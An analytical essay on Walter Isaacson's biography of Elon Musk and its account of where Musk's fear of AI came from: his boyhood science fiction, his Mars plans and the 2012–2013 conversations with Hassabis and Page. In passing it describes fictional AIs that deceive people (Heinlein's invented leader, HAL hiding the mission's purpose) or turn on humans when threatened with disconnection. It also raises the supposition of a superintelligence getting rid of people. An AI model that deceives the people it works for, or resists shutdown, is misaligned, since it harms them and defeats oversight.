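# Walter Isaacson's "Elon Musk" on the origins of Musk's fears about artificial intelligence

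## The biography and how Isaacson gathered his account

*Elon Musk* is a biography by Walter Isaacson, an American journalist and historian, of the entrepreneur who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Simon & Schuster published the 688-page book on 12 September 2023. It includes an account of why Musk came to fear artificial intelligence (AI). Isaacson starts with the science fiction Musk read as a boy in Pretoria, then turns to his hope of preserving human consciousness by settling Mars, and then to a few conversations in 2012 and 2013, after which Musk counted AI among the things that might end humanity. Musk responded by founding AI companies and turning some of his existing ones towards AI. Most of this happened years before Isaacson began work, so the account's value depends heavily on how he gathered it.

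Isaacson had edited TIME magazine, run CNN and the Aspen Institute, a think tank, and written best-selling lives of Benjamin Franklin, Albert Einstein, Leonardo da Vinci and Steve Jobs. He and Musk agreed on the project in 2021. According to Fortune (2023), Musk announced it on Twitter about 20 minutes after they spoke, before Isaacson's agent had heard. Isaacson told Apple News that he had set two conditions. He wanted two years at Musk's side, because a few interviews would not be enough, and Musk would neither read the book in advance nor have any control over it. Musk surprised him by agreeing at once. Shortly before publication, Isaacson said in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's biographer* (2023) that Musk had not asked for a copy and he had not sent one.

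For two years Isaacson walked factory floors and launch pads, sat in on meetings, and interviewed Musk along with his relatives, friends, colleagues and opponents. Musk had no say over the text but some say over the material, since he chose to supply the last part of the AI story. In March 2023 he asked Isaacson to come to Austin, Texas, for a talk he would have only in person, with their phones left in the house. He explained there that he was starting an AI company, and agreed only afterwards that Isaacson could use what he had said about AI. Isaacson, who was then finishing the manuscript, recalled to GeekWire that Musk had told him, "You got another chapter."

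The book has a prologue and 95 short chapters, arranged as chronologically as Musk's habit of running several companies at once allows. Pretoria comes at the start and Mars in chapter 14. The first chapter with AI in its title is chapter 40, "Artificial intelligence", which covers 2012 to 2015. Chapter 41 deals with Tesla's Autopilot driving software, and later chapters cover the brain-implant company Neuralink and the humanoid robot Optimus. Chapters 93 and 94, "AI for cars" and "AI for humans", bring the story to 2023. Readers therefore have to piece together the explanation of Musk's fears from widely separated chapters.

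Isaacson connected some of the book's material himself in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (2023), an adaptation that TIME published on 6 September 2023, six days before the book came out. The excerpt covers the same years as chapter 40, but it treats Musk's 2018 break with the AI laboratory OpenAI briefly and the first months of 2023 at length. Musk's boyhood comes up only at the end, where Isaacson notes that Musk's newest plan for AI resembles the plot of a novel Musk loved as a child. TIME reprinted the piece in its 9 October issue as *The Control Key* (2023).

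### The people and the terms

Demis Hassabis is a video-game designer and AI researcher who co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Larry Page co-founded Google and was a close friend of Musk's for years, and Musk often slept at his house. Sam Altman is a software entrepreneur who co-founded OpenAI with Musk in 2015 and later became its chief executive.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of mental work people can do. In the TIME excerpt, Isaacson reserves the term for machines that can also find their way around factories, offices and the surface of Mars. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Hassabis raised the possibility of such a system with Musk in 2012. AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from harming people or escaping their control.

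### A harsh father and a taste for crisis

Isaacson explains Musk's fear of AI as part of a general theory of Musk. Other children beat Musk regularly when he was a boy. One beating put him in hospital for a week, according to the publisher's description of the book, or for "a few days", as Isaacson told Apple News. When Musk came home, his father, Errol, made him stand for an hour and a half while Errol called him stupid and took the attacker's side. Isaacson sees Errol's cold rages in the adult Musk, and he reports that Musk's mother, Maye, also saw the danger that Elon would become his father.

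On this view, Musk's childhood left him with an appetite for emergencies. When Tesla had become the world's most valuable car company, Isaacson told him he must be feeling good. Musk answered that he did not like feeling good and wanted drama and turmoil in his life. Isaacson told Science Friday that he had heard similar accounts from Musk's second wife, Talulah Riley, who thought Musk associated turmoil with childhood and with love, and from Musk's brother Kimbal, who called him a "drama magnet".

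Isaacson also told PBS (2023) that Musk was a lonely child who sat in the corner of a bookshop, reading science fiction and comics and "imagining himself as an epic hero". In several interviews, he described the result by saying that Musk turned some of his demons into drives. In the TIME excerpt, he applies the whole theory to AI, writing that by early 2023 Musk's "compulsion to ride to the rescue kicked in". He describes AI as the biggest storm brewing and says nobody was more attracted to a storm than Musk.

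Isaacson's portrait of Musk as a man who craves crises and wants to be the one who ends them is plausible, and several people who know Musk well support it. But it doesn't explain why AI in particular frightened him. A man with that temperament could have focused on pandemics or nuclear weapons instead, and Isaacson also uses it to explain Musk's haste over rockets, car production and Twitter. To explain the fear of AI, Isaacson needs the more specific story of the novels, Mars and the conversations with Hassabis and Page. That story relies on what people told Isaacson, and in September 2023 reviewers had just seen that relying on such accounts could lead to errors.

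### The Starlink error

Ukraine's forces came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, after Russia invaded in 2022. In the first edition, Isaacson described a night that year when Ukraine sent submarine drones to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea. He wrote that Musk "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and that the drones "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly". As Isaacson told it, Musk had stopped an attack already under way. The Washington Post printed the passage on 7 September 2023, and CNN reported it as news.

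Musk denied this, posting that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything". He said he had refused an emergency request to switch Starlink on all the way to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson immediately backed down, posting that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea, and that Musk had declined to extend it because he believed, "probably correctly", that the attack would cause a major war. In a second post, Isaacson wrote that his conversations with Musk had led him to "mistakenly" think Musk made the policy that night, but that Musk "now says" the policy was older and he had only reaffirmed it. The Post corrected its excerpt and stated in a note, which KRDO carried in a CNN report, that Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack and refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. According to Kennedy's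 *Isaacson’s screw-up over Crimea will hurt his book*, the publisher promised to correct future editions.

In The Verge's *How the Elon Musk biography exposes Walter Isaacson* (2023), Elizabeth Lopatto went through the source notes for the chapter. They list interviews with Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell and Jared Birchall, who works for Musk; emails from Lauren Dreyer; text messages from the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov, which Musk had provided; and some news articles. None of the articles mentions submarine drones washing ashore. Lopatto argued that Isaacson could have asked Ukrainian or American officers what happened, but did not. When he changed his account, he again relied on Musk's word. Kyrylo Budanov, a Ukrainian general, gave the corrected version some outside support that same weekend, when he said that Starlink had not worked near Crimea for a time and that his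 side had found there was no coverage there.

Isaacson told GeekWire that Musk had said to him, on the night itself, that he was not allowing the use of Starlink. "I made an interpretation", Isaacson said, that Musk had just shut the service off. The error therefore arose during the two years of close access, over an event a few hours old at most, because Isaacson turned Musk's remark into a scene without checking it with anyone who could have contradicted it. For the events of 2012 and 2013, he was working from memories about ten years old. The mistake also came to light only because it embarrassed Musk, who objected, as he would not have done if it had flattered him.

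Every version of the passage says that Musk feared a wider war, an explanation that also came from Musk. Isaacson first wrote that Musk was "probably" right about the danger, but within days he told GeekWire that Musk is "very apocalyptic" and may have overstated it. The fear of AI raises a similar difficulty, because Musk is the main source on his own alarm and Isaacson does not always decide how reasonable it was.

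### Too little judgement, or too little checking

Reviewers had already complained about this closeness. Longreads' *The Journalist and the Billionaire* (2023) quotes Will Oremus of the Washington Post, who worried that "heavy reliance on Musk as a primary source" had kept Isaacson too near his subject. Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times blamed the genre. In lines that Book Marks' *Elon Musk* reprints, he wrote that a biographer of great men may report their cruelty, but "the subject's greatness will be treated as an assumption". Constance Grady, in Vox, called the reporting rigorous and dogged but said the book asks all the wrong questions.

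In her New Yorker review, *How Elon Musk Went from Superhero to Supervillain*, the historian Jill Lepore noted that Isaacson interviewed dozens of people, but that they tend to be chief executives, presidents and founders. She suspected that Isaacson, a former chief executive, would find it hard to distance himself from their worldview. She also found that his chapters on Musk's childhood as a white boy in Pretoria barely mention apartheid. They describe the bullies and Musk's father but little of the country around them. Musk's estranged daughter, Vivian Wilson, says Isaacson never contacted her before printing other people's descriptions of her politics. Isaacson says he tried to reach her through relatives.

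Lopatto's complaint is the most relevant to AI. She wrote in The Verge that Isaacson had accepted Musk's vision of it "wholesale", and the TIME excerpt gives her some support. Isaacson writes there that Musk's engineers were "actually ahead of OpenAI" in building AGI, because Tesla's cars and robots could deal with the physical world and OpenAI's chatbots could not. The claim depends on Isaacson's demanding definition of AGI, and it comes between an admission and a boast by Musk, so it is hard to tell whose opinion it is. Isaacson quotes no engineer from outside Musk's companies on the point.

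Isaacson says he tells stories and lets readers decide what to make of Musk. "I'm not trying to preach at you", he told GeekWire. When Apple News asked whether he had confronted Musk with Tesla's injury rate, he said he would not call it confronting. He would ask Musk what he was doing and why. The Kirkus Reviews critic gave the book a star but found Musk's warts "nearly beyond counting" and concluded that it would be incorrect to call him a genius. That verdict suggests Isaacson did not force the idea of Musk's greatness on every reader.

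This is a reasonable reply to Merchant, since a biographer may leave judgment to readers who have the facts. It is a much weaker reply to Lopatto, because readers cannot check the facts themselves. Her smaller example is a wilderness camp that Musk attended as a boy, where, Isaacson writes in the book's opening paragraphs, "every few years, one of the kids would die". Lopatto checked the notes and found no schoolmate among Isaacson's interviewees and no news report of a death. The story may be true, but it is also just what a family might say if it wanted people to think Elon Musk was tough, and Isaacson's readers cannot tell which.

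### What Isaacson saw and what he heard about later

Isaacson's evidence for the AI story is much better for its end than for its beginning, because he was often with Musk from 2021 to the spring of 2023. He attended a weekly meeting called "Mars Colonizer", where engineers discussed what settlers would wear and how they would govern themselves. He heard Musk, walking by a launch pad late at night, repeatedly tell himself that humanity had to get to Mars. He was in the conference room at Twitter when Musk cut off outside access to the site's data, partly to keep Google and Microsoft from training AI on it. He also sat beside the pool in Austin while Musk wondered aloud how to make AI safe. Isaacson is a first-hand witness to what Musk was saying about AI in 2023 and how he looked when he said it, though Musk knew he was talking to his biographer.

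Isaacson did not witness the origins of Musk's fears about AI. Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory in 2012, nine years before Isaacson began work on the biography, and Musk and Page had their best-known argument at a birthday party in 2013. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the factory visit, so that account does not rest on Musk alone. The account of the argument is less well supported. In the TIME excerpt, Isaacson quotes Musk's retorts but only paraphrases Page's arguments, and Fortune (2023), reporting on the book, described the falling-out as something Musk had detailed. The evidence for the 1980s is weaker still. Relatives could tell Isaacson that Musk read a great deal as a boy, but only Musk could tell him what the reading had made him fear, and by then Musk had been warning people, including Barack Obama, about AI for most of a decade.

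## The science fiction Musk read as a boy

Isaacson describes Musk's reading in chapter 4, "The Seeker", which covers Pretoria in the 1980s. As Musk entered his teens, he found no answer in religion or science to where the universe came from or why it existed, and he became "real depressed" at the thought that life might have no meaning. He tried Nietzsche, Heidegger and Schopenhauer, who in Isaacson's words turned his "confusion into despair". *Elon Musk by Walter Isaacson*, a reader's collection of extracts from the book, quotes Musk as saying, "I do not recommend reading Nietzsche as a teenager." Science fiction rescued him from this despair, and he read all of it in his school and local libraries, then pressed the librarians to order more.

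Musk has told this story for years, with some changes in detail. He told the journalist Alison van Diggelen, in an interview quoted by the blog Farnam Street, that the crisis came when he was "12 or 15" and that nobody should read Nietzsche and Schopenhauer at 14. In December 2026 he told Tablet magazine's interview series God Coded that he had been 11 or 12, according to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In both interviews he says Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* ended his despair, and AI plays no part in the crisis or his recovery.

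Isaacson introduces AI through two other authors, Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Their books may have made Musk afraid of AI, or may only have given him words and images to describe a fear he later got from something else. Or they may just be a suitable beginning for a story that he and Isaacson put together decades later. Isaacson describes the books briefly and not always accurately, so it helps to know their plots.

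### Heinlein's friendly computer

Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) takes place in the 2070s, when Earth uses the Moon as a penal colony. The authorities have connected so much equipment to their main computer that it has become self-aware. Only Manuel, a repairman, has noticed, and he calls it Mike. The computer is lonely and fond of practical jokes, and it joins Manuel and his friends in a plot to free the Moon. It calculates their chances of success, runs their secret communications and invents a human leader, Adam Selene, whom the colonists follow, not knowing he doesn't exist. When war comes, Mike directs the catapult that hurls rocks at Earth. The colonists win, but after Earth's attack on the Moon, Mike stops speaking, and Manuel never finds out why.

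Isaacson writes that the computer "sacrifices its life", which makes its silence a deliberate act, though Heinlein leaves it unexplained. He also says the novel raises an issue that became central to Musk's life, whether AI will protect humanity or whether machines will "develop intentions of their own and become a threat to humans". Mike does develop intentions of its own, and they are good for nearly everyone in the story except the people bombarded with rocks.

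Heinlein treats Mike as a friend, and the book ends with Manuel missing the computer. An anxious reader could still find a warning here, since a machine that can fake a politician and bombard a planet would be dangerous whichever side it was on. The question about threatening machines is in Isaacson's words, not Musk's. Musk has often recommended the novel, but liking a book about a heroic computer is weak evidence that it made him afraid of computers.

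### Asimov's laws and the tweet about SpaceX

Asimov is a better candidate for the source of Musk's fears, and the one Isaacson relies on most. Isaacson told Apple News that Musk took from Asimov "the fear that robots could leave us behind" and that AI could harm humanity. In the book, he writes that Asimov's robot stories formulate laws "designed to make sure robots do not get out of control".

Asimov published the Three Laws of Robotics in 1942, in the story "Runaround":

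1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Many of the stories are puzzles about how these rules misfire. In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool. There is danger near the pool, and the builders have strengthened the robot's Third Law, which governs self-preservation, to protect their investment. The weak order draws the robot in and the strengthened law pushes it back, so the robot, which means no harm, runs in circles until one of the men risks his life and the First Law overrides everything else. Asimov had grown tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, so he wrote about machines with safeguards instead.

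Asimov named the Zeroth Law in *Robots and Empire* (1985), published when Musk was about 14. It forbids a robot to harm humanity, or to let humanity come to harm through inaction, and it outranks the other three laws. It is the most alarming of the four because a robot that follows it may hurt individuals for what it takes to be the good of the species. In the novel, a robot called Giskard allows a plot to make Earth slowly radioactive, reasoning that people will then leave and settle the galaxy.

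This plot explains a tweet that Isaacson quotes, in which Musk wrote decades later that "Foundation Series & Zeroth Law are fundamental to the creation of SpaceX" (Berger, 2023, *These 3 science fiction authors inspired Elon Musk’s creation of SpaceX*). The *Foundation* books, also by Asimov, follow a colony that scientists establish at the edge of a collapsing galactic empire to preserve human knowledge. Musk therefore drew a reason to build rockets from a rule for robots and a story about the fall of civilisation. Berger also connects the Zeroth Law with the founding of OpenAI, but that is her own inference, and Musk's tweet does not mention AI.

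In a 2009 New Yorker profile, before anyone had reported that Musk was worried about AI, he said that the heroes of the books he grew up with, Asimov's *Foundation* and J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, "always felt a duty to save the world". The remark, which Farnam Street reprints, also supports Isaacson's picture of a boy who wanted to be a rescuer, but it doesn't show what he wanted to rescue people from.

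### Adams and the answer 42

Isaacson says the book that most influenced Musk's "wonder years" was *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comedy that began on BBC radio in 1978 and became a novel the next year. Aliens called Vogons demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass, and an Englishman named Arthur Dent escapes by hitching a ride on one of their ships. He later learns that a race of clever beings once built a computer, Deep Thought, and asked it for the answer to life, the universe and everything. After seven and a half million years it replied "42" and told them they had never known what the question was. It then designed a bigger computer to find the question. That computer was Earth, which the Vogons destroyed five minutes before it would have finished.

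Adams's machines are mostly a nuisance. The spaceship's computer is unbearably cheerful, and Marvin, a robot with an enormous brain, is depressed because nobody gives him anything worth doing. The threat to humanity comes from bureaucrats, and the two humans who survive do so by leaving the planet.

Musk told Isaacson he learned from *The Hitchhiker's Guide* that people need to extend the scope of consciousness so that they can ask better questions about the universe. (Berger prints the phrase as "the scope of science", but Musk says "consciousness" in his other tellings, and extending consciousness later became his reason for going to Mars.) New Humanist's *Elon Musk claims to be inspired by The Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that he put the book's advice, "DON'T PANIC!", on the dashboard of a Tesla he launched on a rocket, and that he plans to name his first ship to Mars after one in the story.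 A link between Adams and AI appears only much later, in Musk's description of the purpose of his company xAI.

### How AI joined the list of missions

AI is not among the concerns Musk recalls having as a student, though one would expect it to be if these novels had made him afraid of it in the 1980s. In chapter 9, which covers 1994 and 1995, he recalls thinking about what would truly affect humanity and says, "I came up with three: the internet, sustainable energy, and space travel."

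Isaacson gave a different list when he was promoting the book. He told Apple News that Musk had felt three missions "since childhood", which were space exploration, sustainable energy and AI. AI had replaced the internet, and the missions now dated from Musk's boyhood in Pretoria instead of his last years as a student. The new list fits the companies Musk was running in 2023 better than it fits what he remembered wanting in 1995. Isaacson also said that Musk had been talking about the dangers of AI for 20 years (since about 2003), although in his book the subject becomes urgent only when Hassabis visits SpaceX in 2012.

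Musk himself, however, gave a longer list from his student days when Tim Urban profiled him in 2015 for the blog Wait But Why. It included the three items in Isaacson's book, plus AI and the rewriting of human genes. If that is right, Musk thought in his early twenties that AI would matter a great deal, though he did not necessarily fear it.

Both lists are memories, so it is hard to choose between them. The longer one appeared a year after Musk began warning the public about AI, when he had a reason to remember an early interest in it. Isaacson's chapter 9 is slightly better evidence, because Isaacson printed a list without AI even though one with AI would have suited his argument. In the book, Robin Ren, Musk's partner in the physics lab at the University of Pennsylvania, independently remembers that Musk "kept talking about making a rocket that could go to Mars" and read papers about batteries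 over lunch. Ren's recollections support the interest in space and electric cars, but they are not evidence either way about AI.

### The same boyhood in an earlier biography

Ashlee Vance, a technology journalist, had already described Musk's reading in a 2015 biography that drew on more than 200 interviews and dozens of hours with Musk. In a passage reproduced in rustybolt.info's *Elon Musk By Ashlee Vance* (2021), the young Musk tries out several ideologies, returns to Adams and decides that people should "strive for greater collective enlightenment". Vance said in a podcast interview, reposted in midtownblogger's *SCI-FI HELPED INSPIRE ELON MUSK TO SAVE THE WORLD*, that science fiction had been a calling for Musk, who from very early on was "locked in to space as this thing he had to do".

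Vance knew about Musk's fear of AI but explained it quite differently. He remembered asking Musk how he was and hearing, "I'm afraid Larry Page is going to kill us all." Musk sounded depressed, not amused. Vance put this down to Musk's friendship with Page and his earlier investment in Google's DeepMind, and said it was "just starting to freak Elon out". Talulah Riley told Vance that she and Musk frightened each other by talking about it late into the night.

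The two biographers had much the same boyhood to work with, but only Isaacson, writing later, found the beginnings of Musk's fears about AI there. Vance's silence does not settle whether they began then. In 2015 AI was a small part of Musk's public life, so a biographer had little reason to look for the roots of those fears in Pretoria. Isaacson had a strong reason to look, because by the time he was finishing his book, ChatGPT had come out and Musk was starting an AI company. But Vance spoke to Musk while the fear was fresh, and described it as new.

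### Did Musk understand what he read?

Before Jill Lepore reviewed Isaacson's book and faulted its account of apartheid, Michigan Public (2022) interviewed her about her podcast series *The Evening Rocket*, in which she traced Musk's vision of the future partly to his love of science fiction. A heading in Next Big Idea Club's *What Elon Musk Is Getting Wrong About the Future* sums up one of her complaints, that science fiction isn't a user's guide but Musk doesn't get that.

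In her review, Lepore applied the complaint to Adams. She quoted Musk's lesson about extending consciousness, noted that Isaacson did not question it, and replied that the story is a satire on empire and the very rich. Adams does include a planet, Magrathea, whose inhabitants build luxury worlds to order for merchants bored with the ones they own. Lepore has a point, but Musk did not invent his lesson, since Deep Thought does tell its makers that they never knew the question. Musk took one joke seriously and ignored others that might have applied to him. In the December 2026 interview, he admitted to a similar, earlier misreading. He read *Animal Farm* at eight, thought it was a story about talking animals, and could not see why the author was so cruel to the old horse.

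Lepore widened her criticism in an October 2026 interview, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026). She said that Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen all speak fondly of the science fiction of their boyhoods, but care about "a weirdly narrow band" of it and read it in counterintuitive ways.

She is criticizing these men's politics, but her observation is also a problem for Isaacson. If so many technology executives grew up on Asimov and Heinlein, the books alone cannot explain why Musk became so much more alarmed than others, including Page's colleagues at Google and later Altman. James Wallace Harris, who runs the blog Classics of Science Fiction, had a similar doubt while reading Isaacson. He had read the same novels as Musk, and wondered whether the billionaires would have built the same technology if they had never read any.

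### Terminator, Star Trek and HAL

Musk still explains AI with stories, but most of those he used in 2026 are not in "The Seeker". In April he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he accuses of betraying its charitable purpose. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and that "We don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome." In James Cameron's 1984 film, a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity. Musk wanted an outcome like *Star Trek*, Gene Roddenberry's series about a peaceful future in which computers work for the crew.

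In October he gave Isaacson a more careful example on the podcast The Builders. In Huxiu's translation of that conversation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he discusses HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As Musk told it, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and it found it could obey both by delivering them dead. Musk concluded that nobody should ever force an AI to lie. His version simplifies Clarke's novel, where the conflict first makes HAL malfunction, and HAL turns on the crew once they plan to disconnect it. The robot in Asimov's "Runaround" also has two instructions it cannot reconcile, but it only runs in circles.

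In the Tablet interview in December, Musk also said he liked *Blade Runner* but found its eye test for artificial humans silly, because a metal detector would expose them at once. He told an old joke in which scientists ask ever cleverer AIs whether God exists, until one replies that he does now. Fredric Brown published much the same story in 1954 as "Answer".

These references are good evidence that science fiction gave Musk a vocabulary for AI and, with HAL, something closer to a theory of how it might go wrong, but they do little to show that it caused his fear. *2001* and *The Terminator* both came out before he left Pretoria, so he could have seen them there, but Isaacson's chapter focuses on much gentler machines. When Musk warned his Twitter followers in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", he was recommending *Superintelligence*, a non-fiction book by the philosopher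 Nick Bostrom. In the testimony where he brought up *Terminator*, he said that his concerns had crystallised in a conversation with Larry Page, which he dated to 2015, when he was in his forties.

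## Mars, consciousness and the arguments of 2012 and 2013

Isaacson dates Musk's fear of AI to 2012, three years before the conversation Musk described to the jury, and traces it to his plan to send people to Mars, which at first had nothing to do with computers. Chapter 14, "Mars", covers the founding of SpaceX. After losing his job as head of the payments company PayPal, Musk looked up NASA's schedule for sending people to Mars and found that there wasn't one. In 2002 he founded SpaceX to make humanity multiplanetary, so that people would live on more than one planet and a disaster on Earth would not kill everyone.

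Musk still gives this reason. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that at the trial in April 2026 he called making life interplanetary "life insurance for life as we know it". According to UnHerd's *Elon Musk's plan to save humanity* (2026), he pictures humanity as "a dim and flickering light of consciousness set amid an endless dark".

Musk's main evidence that consciousness is rare is that we have seen no sign of it beyond Earth. In the December 2026 interview, which Huxiu translated, he said that SpaceX has 11,000 satellites in orbit and has never had to steer one around an alien ship. People have been writing for about 5,500 years, roughly a millionth of the Earth's history. He suggested that other civilisations may have flourished for ten million years and died out long before we could notice them.

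### Lunch at the rocket factory

Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory. As Isaacson tells it in the TIME excerpt, they sat in the canteen above the assembly lines while Musk explained that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines could become superintelligent and perhaps decide to get rid of people. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He concluded that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor what it was doing.

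The reasoning that Musk took away from the lunch runs roughly like this:

1. Consciousness is precious and, as far as anyone knows, exists only on Earth.
2. While it exists on one planet, a single disaster could end it.
3. AI could displace or destroy humanity.
4. AI therefore belongs on the list with war, asteroids and collapse, and is one more reason to settle Mars.

The New York Times investigation *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the same lunch a little differently. In this version, Musk wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them. Musk was speechless because he had not thought of that.

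In Isaacson's account, Hassabis gives Musk another reason to go to Mars, while in Metz and colleagues' account he points out a flaw in the plan. In both, the danger is new to Musk, which fits Ashlee Vance's impression that the fear was recent.

Hassabis was also looking for money. Metz and colleagues report that he spent a year preparing to meet the investor Peter Thiel, whose attention he planned to catch with chess, and that Thiel and his firm then invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind. Thiel's fund had also invested in SpaceX, and it organised the conference where Hassabis met Musk. DeepMind's founders, who had named the company partly after Deep Thought in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, thought that understanding the risks of AI made them the right people to build it. Hassabis's warning may have been sincere, but it also gave anyone who accepted it a reason to invest in his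 company.

Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run, and he broke it for DeepMind. The stake let him watch the company but gave him no control over it, as he discovered when Google bought DeepMind.

### Whether Mars is a refuge from AI

War, asteroids and collapse would happen on Earth, and a colony on Mars that could feed itself would survive them. But AI could follow people to Mars, as Hassabis pointed out at lunch in the version by Metz and colleagues. A system able to destroy humanity could presumably build a rocket. It might not need one, since a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes and settlers would rely on computers for air, water and power. Settlers would probably also take advanced AI with them, since Isaacson's idea of AGI includes machines that can work on Mars.

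Mars would still be useful in some AI disasters. If somebody used AI to design a virus, or automated weapons set off a nuclear war, the settlers would be as safe as they would be from an ordinary plague or war. They would also be safe from a system that wrecked the Earth's power stations and then stopped working for lack of electricity. But Mars offers very little protection in the case Hassabis raised, a superintelligence that plans to get people out of the way.

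Time is also a problem. In Austin in March 2023, Musk wondered aloud how long people had to build a lasting colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth, and told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that AI would exceed human intelligence in five years and that humans would no longer be in charge of the world in ten. Earth and Mars line up well for a launch only about every 26 months, so ten years would allow four or five launch opportunities to build a self-sufficient town on a planet nobody has yet visited.

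When Musk spoke to Isaacson again in October 2026, he said that people could not expect to control machines a million times cleverer than themselves. In Huxiu's translation, he expected a superintelligence to treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without bothering to rule them. If he is right, people on Mars would depend on that superintelligence for their safety as much as people on Earth would. In December he also spoke of storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. An archive is easier to build than a town, but it would preserve only a record of consciousness.

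### Too few children

Musk's worry about falling birth rates comes from the same belief. During the talk in Austin, as he and Shivon Zilis, a Neuralink executive, sat with their 16-month-old twins on their laps, he told Isaacson that the amount of human intelligence was levelling off because people were not having enough children. Computer intelligence, meanwhile, was growing like "Moore's Law on steroids". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At some point, Musk said, digital brainpower would dwarf biological brainpower.

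More babies would barely affect that comparison. If computing power doubled every two years, doubling the human population would delay the machines by only two years. Musk thought computing power was growing faster than that, which would make the delay shorter. He has since conceded the point, saying in Huxiu's translation of the December interview that even several trillion people could not compete, because there may eventually be millions of times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence.

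Low birth rates could threaten humanity even without AI, since a population that keeps shrinking eventually disappears. Musk's favourite picture of the future also includes children. He takes it from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people, and he said in December that such guardians would encourage humans to reproduce. If Metz and colleagues are right that in 2012 he gave overpopulation as a reason for going to Mars, he had reversed his view by 2023.

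The worry about births also depends on human minds mattering more than artificial ones. If conscious machines mattered just as much, the vast digital intelligence Musk forecasts could be very good for consciousness. Larry Page made much the same objection to him in Napa Valley.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

A few weeks after the lunch with Hassabis, Isaacson writes, Musk described DeepMind to Page, and he kept bringing up the dangers of AI when he stayed at Page's house. They argued in front of other people at Musk's birthday party in Napa. Musk said that without safeguards AI might replace humans and make them irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this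 was sentimental, and asked why consciousness would be worth less in a machine. He called Musk a "specist" (speciesist), someone who favours their own species merely because it is theirs. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk said, and added, with an expletive, that he liked humanity.

Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the guests, so their account does not depend on Musk alone. They write that the argument took place by a fire pit after dinner on the first night of a three-day party, and that some of the 30 or more guests moved closer to listen. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, spoke in a whisper. He said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that in that case people were doomed. Many of the listeners seemed astonished but amused, and took it for the sort of debate that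 often breaks out at Silicon Valley parties.

Page's position is harsher in Musk's testimony. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk told the jury that he had asked Page, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Courthouse News noted that Musk spoke in a monotone for most of the day and was most animated when describing these conversations. In another version he gave in December, translated by Huxiu, Musk said he had told Page they must make sure that humans, and not only machine consciousness, still existed in the future. He said that when Page called him a speciesist, he asked which team Page was on.

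Page may have said all of these things. Musk says he slept at Page's house once or twice a month and that they discussed the future of AI dozens of times, perhaps a hundred. But predicting that people will merge with machines is very different from not minding if everyone dies. The harshest version came from Musk during a lawsuit, when he wanted to convince the jury that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from Google. He had also had practice telling the story, which Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* calls "oft-told".

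Page's public remarks from the period suggest that he did care about humanity's survival. In 2014 he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which was "a worthy goal". Thier (2023) quotes the remark in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*. Page may have been speaking generously about a friend, and someone can want a backup of humanity while expecting machines to overtake it, but the remark would still be odd from a man who did not mind humanity's extinction.

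### Consciousness, or human consciousness

Isaacson usually writes that Musk wants to preserve *human* consciousness, but the argument for Mars mostly works without the word "human". If consciousness is valuable because it is rare, conscious machines would preserve it too, and they might do it better because they would not need air or food. Page's objection is therefore very strong against anyone who wants to preserve any kind of consciousness, but it has no force against someone who wants human beings in particular to survive, because a machine is not a human being even if it is conscious.

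Musk seems to have meant human consciousness all along. Dogs and octopuses are probably conscious, and some animals would survive many of the disasters he lists, yet he talks as if consciousness would then be gone.

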